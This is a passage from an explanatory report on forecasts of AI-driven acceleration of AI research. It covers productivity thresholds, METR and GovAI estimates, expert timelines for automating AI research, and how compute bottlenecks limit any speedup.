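On these figures, AI has been well short of the threshold on average since early 2025, though its effect may have risen rapidly in recent months. If the first eight of the 16 points raised productivity by 2 percent each, the last eight must have raised it by about 15 percent each for productivity to reach four times its starting level. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is probably rising, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

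The threshold is also uncertain. The cited estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3-fold to 10-fold a year. At 10-fold, the return to research would be ln 10/ln 3, or 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, which is below the 9 percent figure but still above the 2.9 percent figure. If research effort has grown faster than assumed, for instance because agent compute has grown rapidly, the return is lower and the threshold higher.

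The weakest input is the effect of capability on research effort, for which Cunningham and colleagues say they have "almost no evidence". They ask for randomised trials that measure what extra capability adds, and METR's November pilot is a small step towards that. The pilot's 1.8-fold speedup would exceed 15 percent per point if Fable 5 scores less than about four points above Opus 4.6, or less than about 1.3 points above it if labour is a third of research. Both thresholds assume that the speedup on one easily measured task applies to all of a researcher's work.

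### Forecasts and the assumption behind them

In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), participants estimated the chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast over some two-year period before 2029. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The median estimate was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions.

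A threefold acceleration is a demanding standard. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold. Tripling that pace would mean three years of growth in one, which is 12³, or 1,728-fold a year. If training compute kept growing fourfold, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve 432-fold a year instead of threefold.

Other forecasts are about when AI could do the research rather than how much faster it would go. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark of Anthropic said in May 2026 that there was a 60 percent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Kwa's simple model from February 2026, summarised in METR's *Notes*, predicts that AI will have automated 99 percent of AI research and development by about 2032.

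In November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved his forecast for AI progress earlier. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The speed of AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

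Ege Erdil expects full automation to take longer. In a debate on November 27, which Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

Erdil and Patel disagree less than their dates suggest, since Erdil takes seriously an explosion within about two years and Patel's forecast is about ability rather than speed. How well progress in mathematics predicts progress in AI research depends largely on compute, because a computer can check a proof without training a model, but researchers have to test a better training method in training runs.

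Fast and slow forecasts differ on whether useful experiments must use more compute as the largest training runs grow. GovAI calculates that if they don't have to, and no other bottleneck appears, full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half, given current estimates of the returns to research. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

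GovAI says the limited data suggest that better software alone cannot produce an explosion if experiments have to grow with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ make opposite assumptions about whether experiments have to grow this way. Tadepalli found self-sustaining acceleration 49 percent of the time in simulations that make neither assumption.

Suppose automation gives a laboratory 1,000 times the research labour but no more chips. With a labour share of one third, research goes ten times as fast at σ = 1 but less than 1.5 times as fast at σ = 0.5. If σ is close to zero, research hardly speeds up until the laboratory gets more chips or learns to run smaller experiments.
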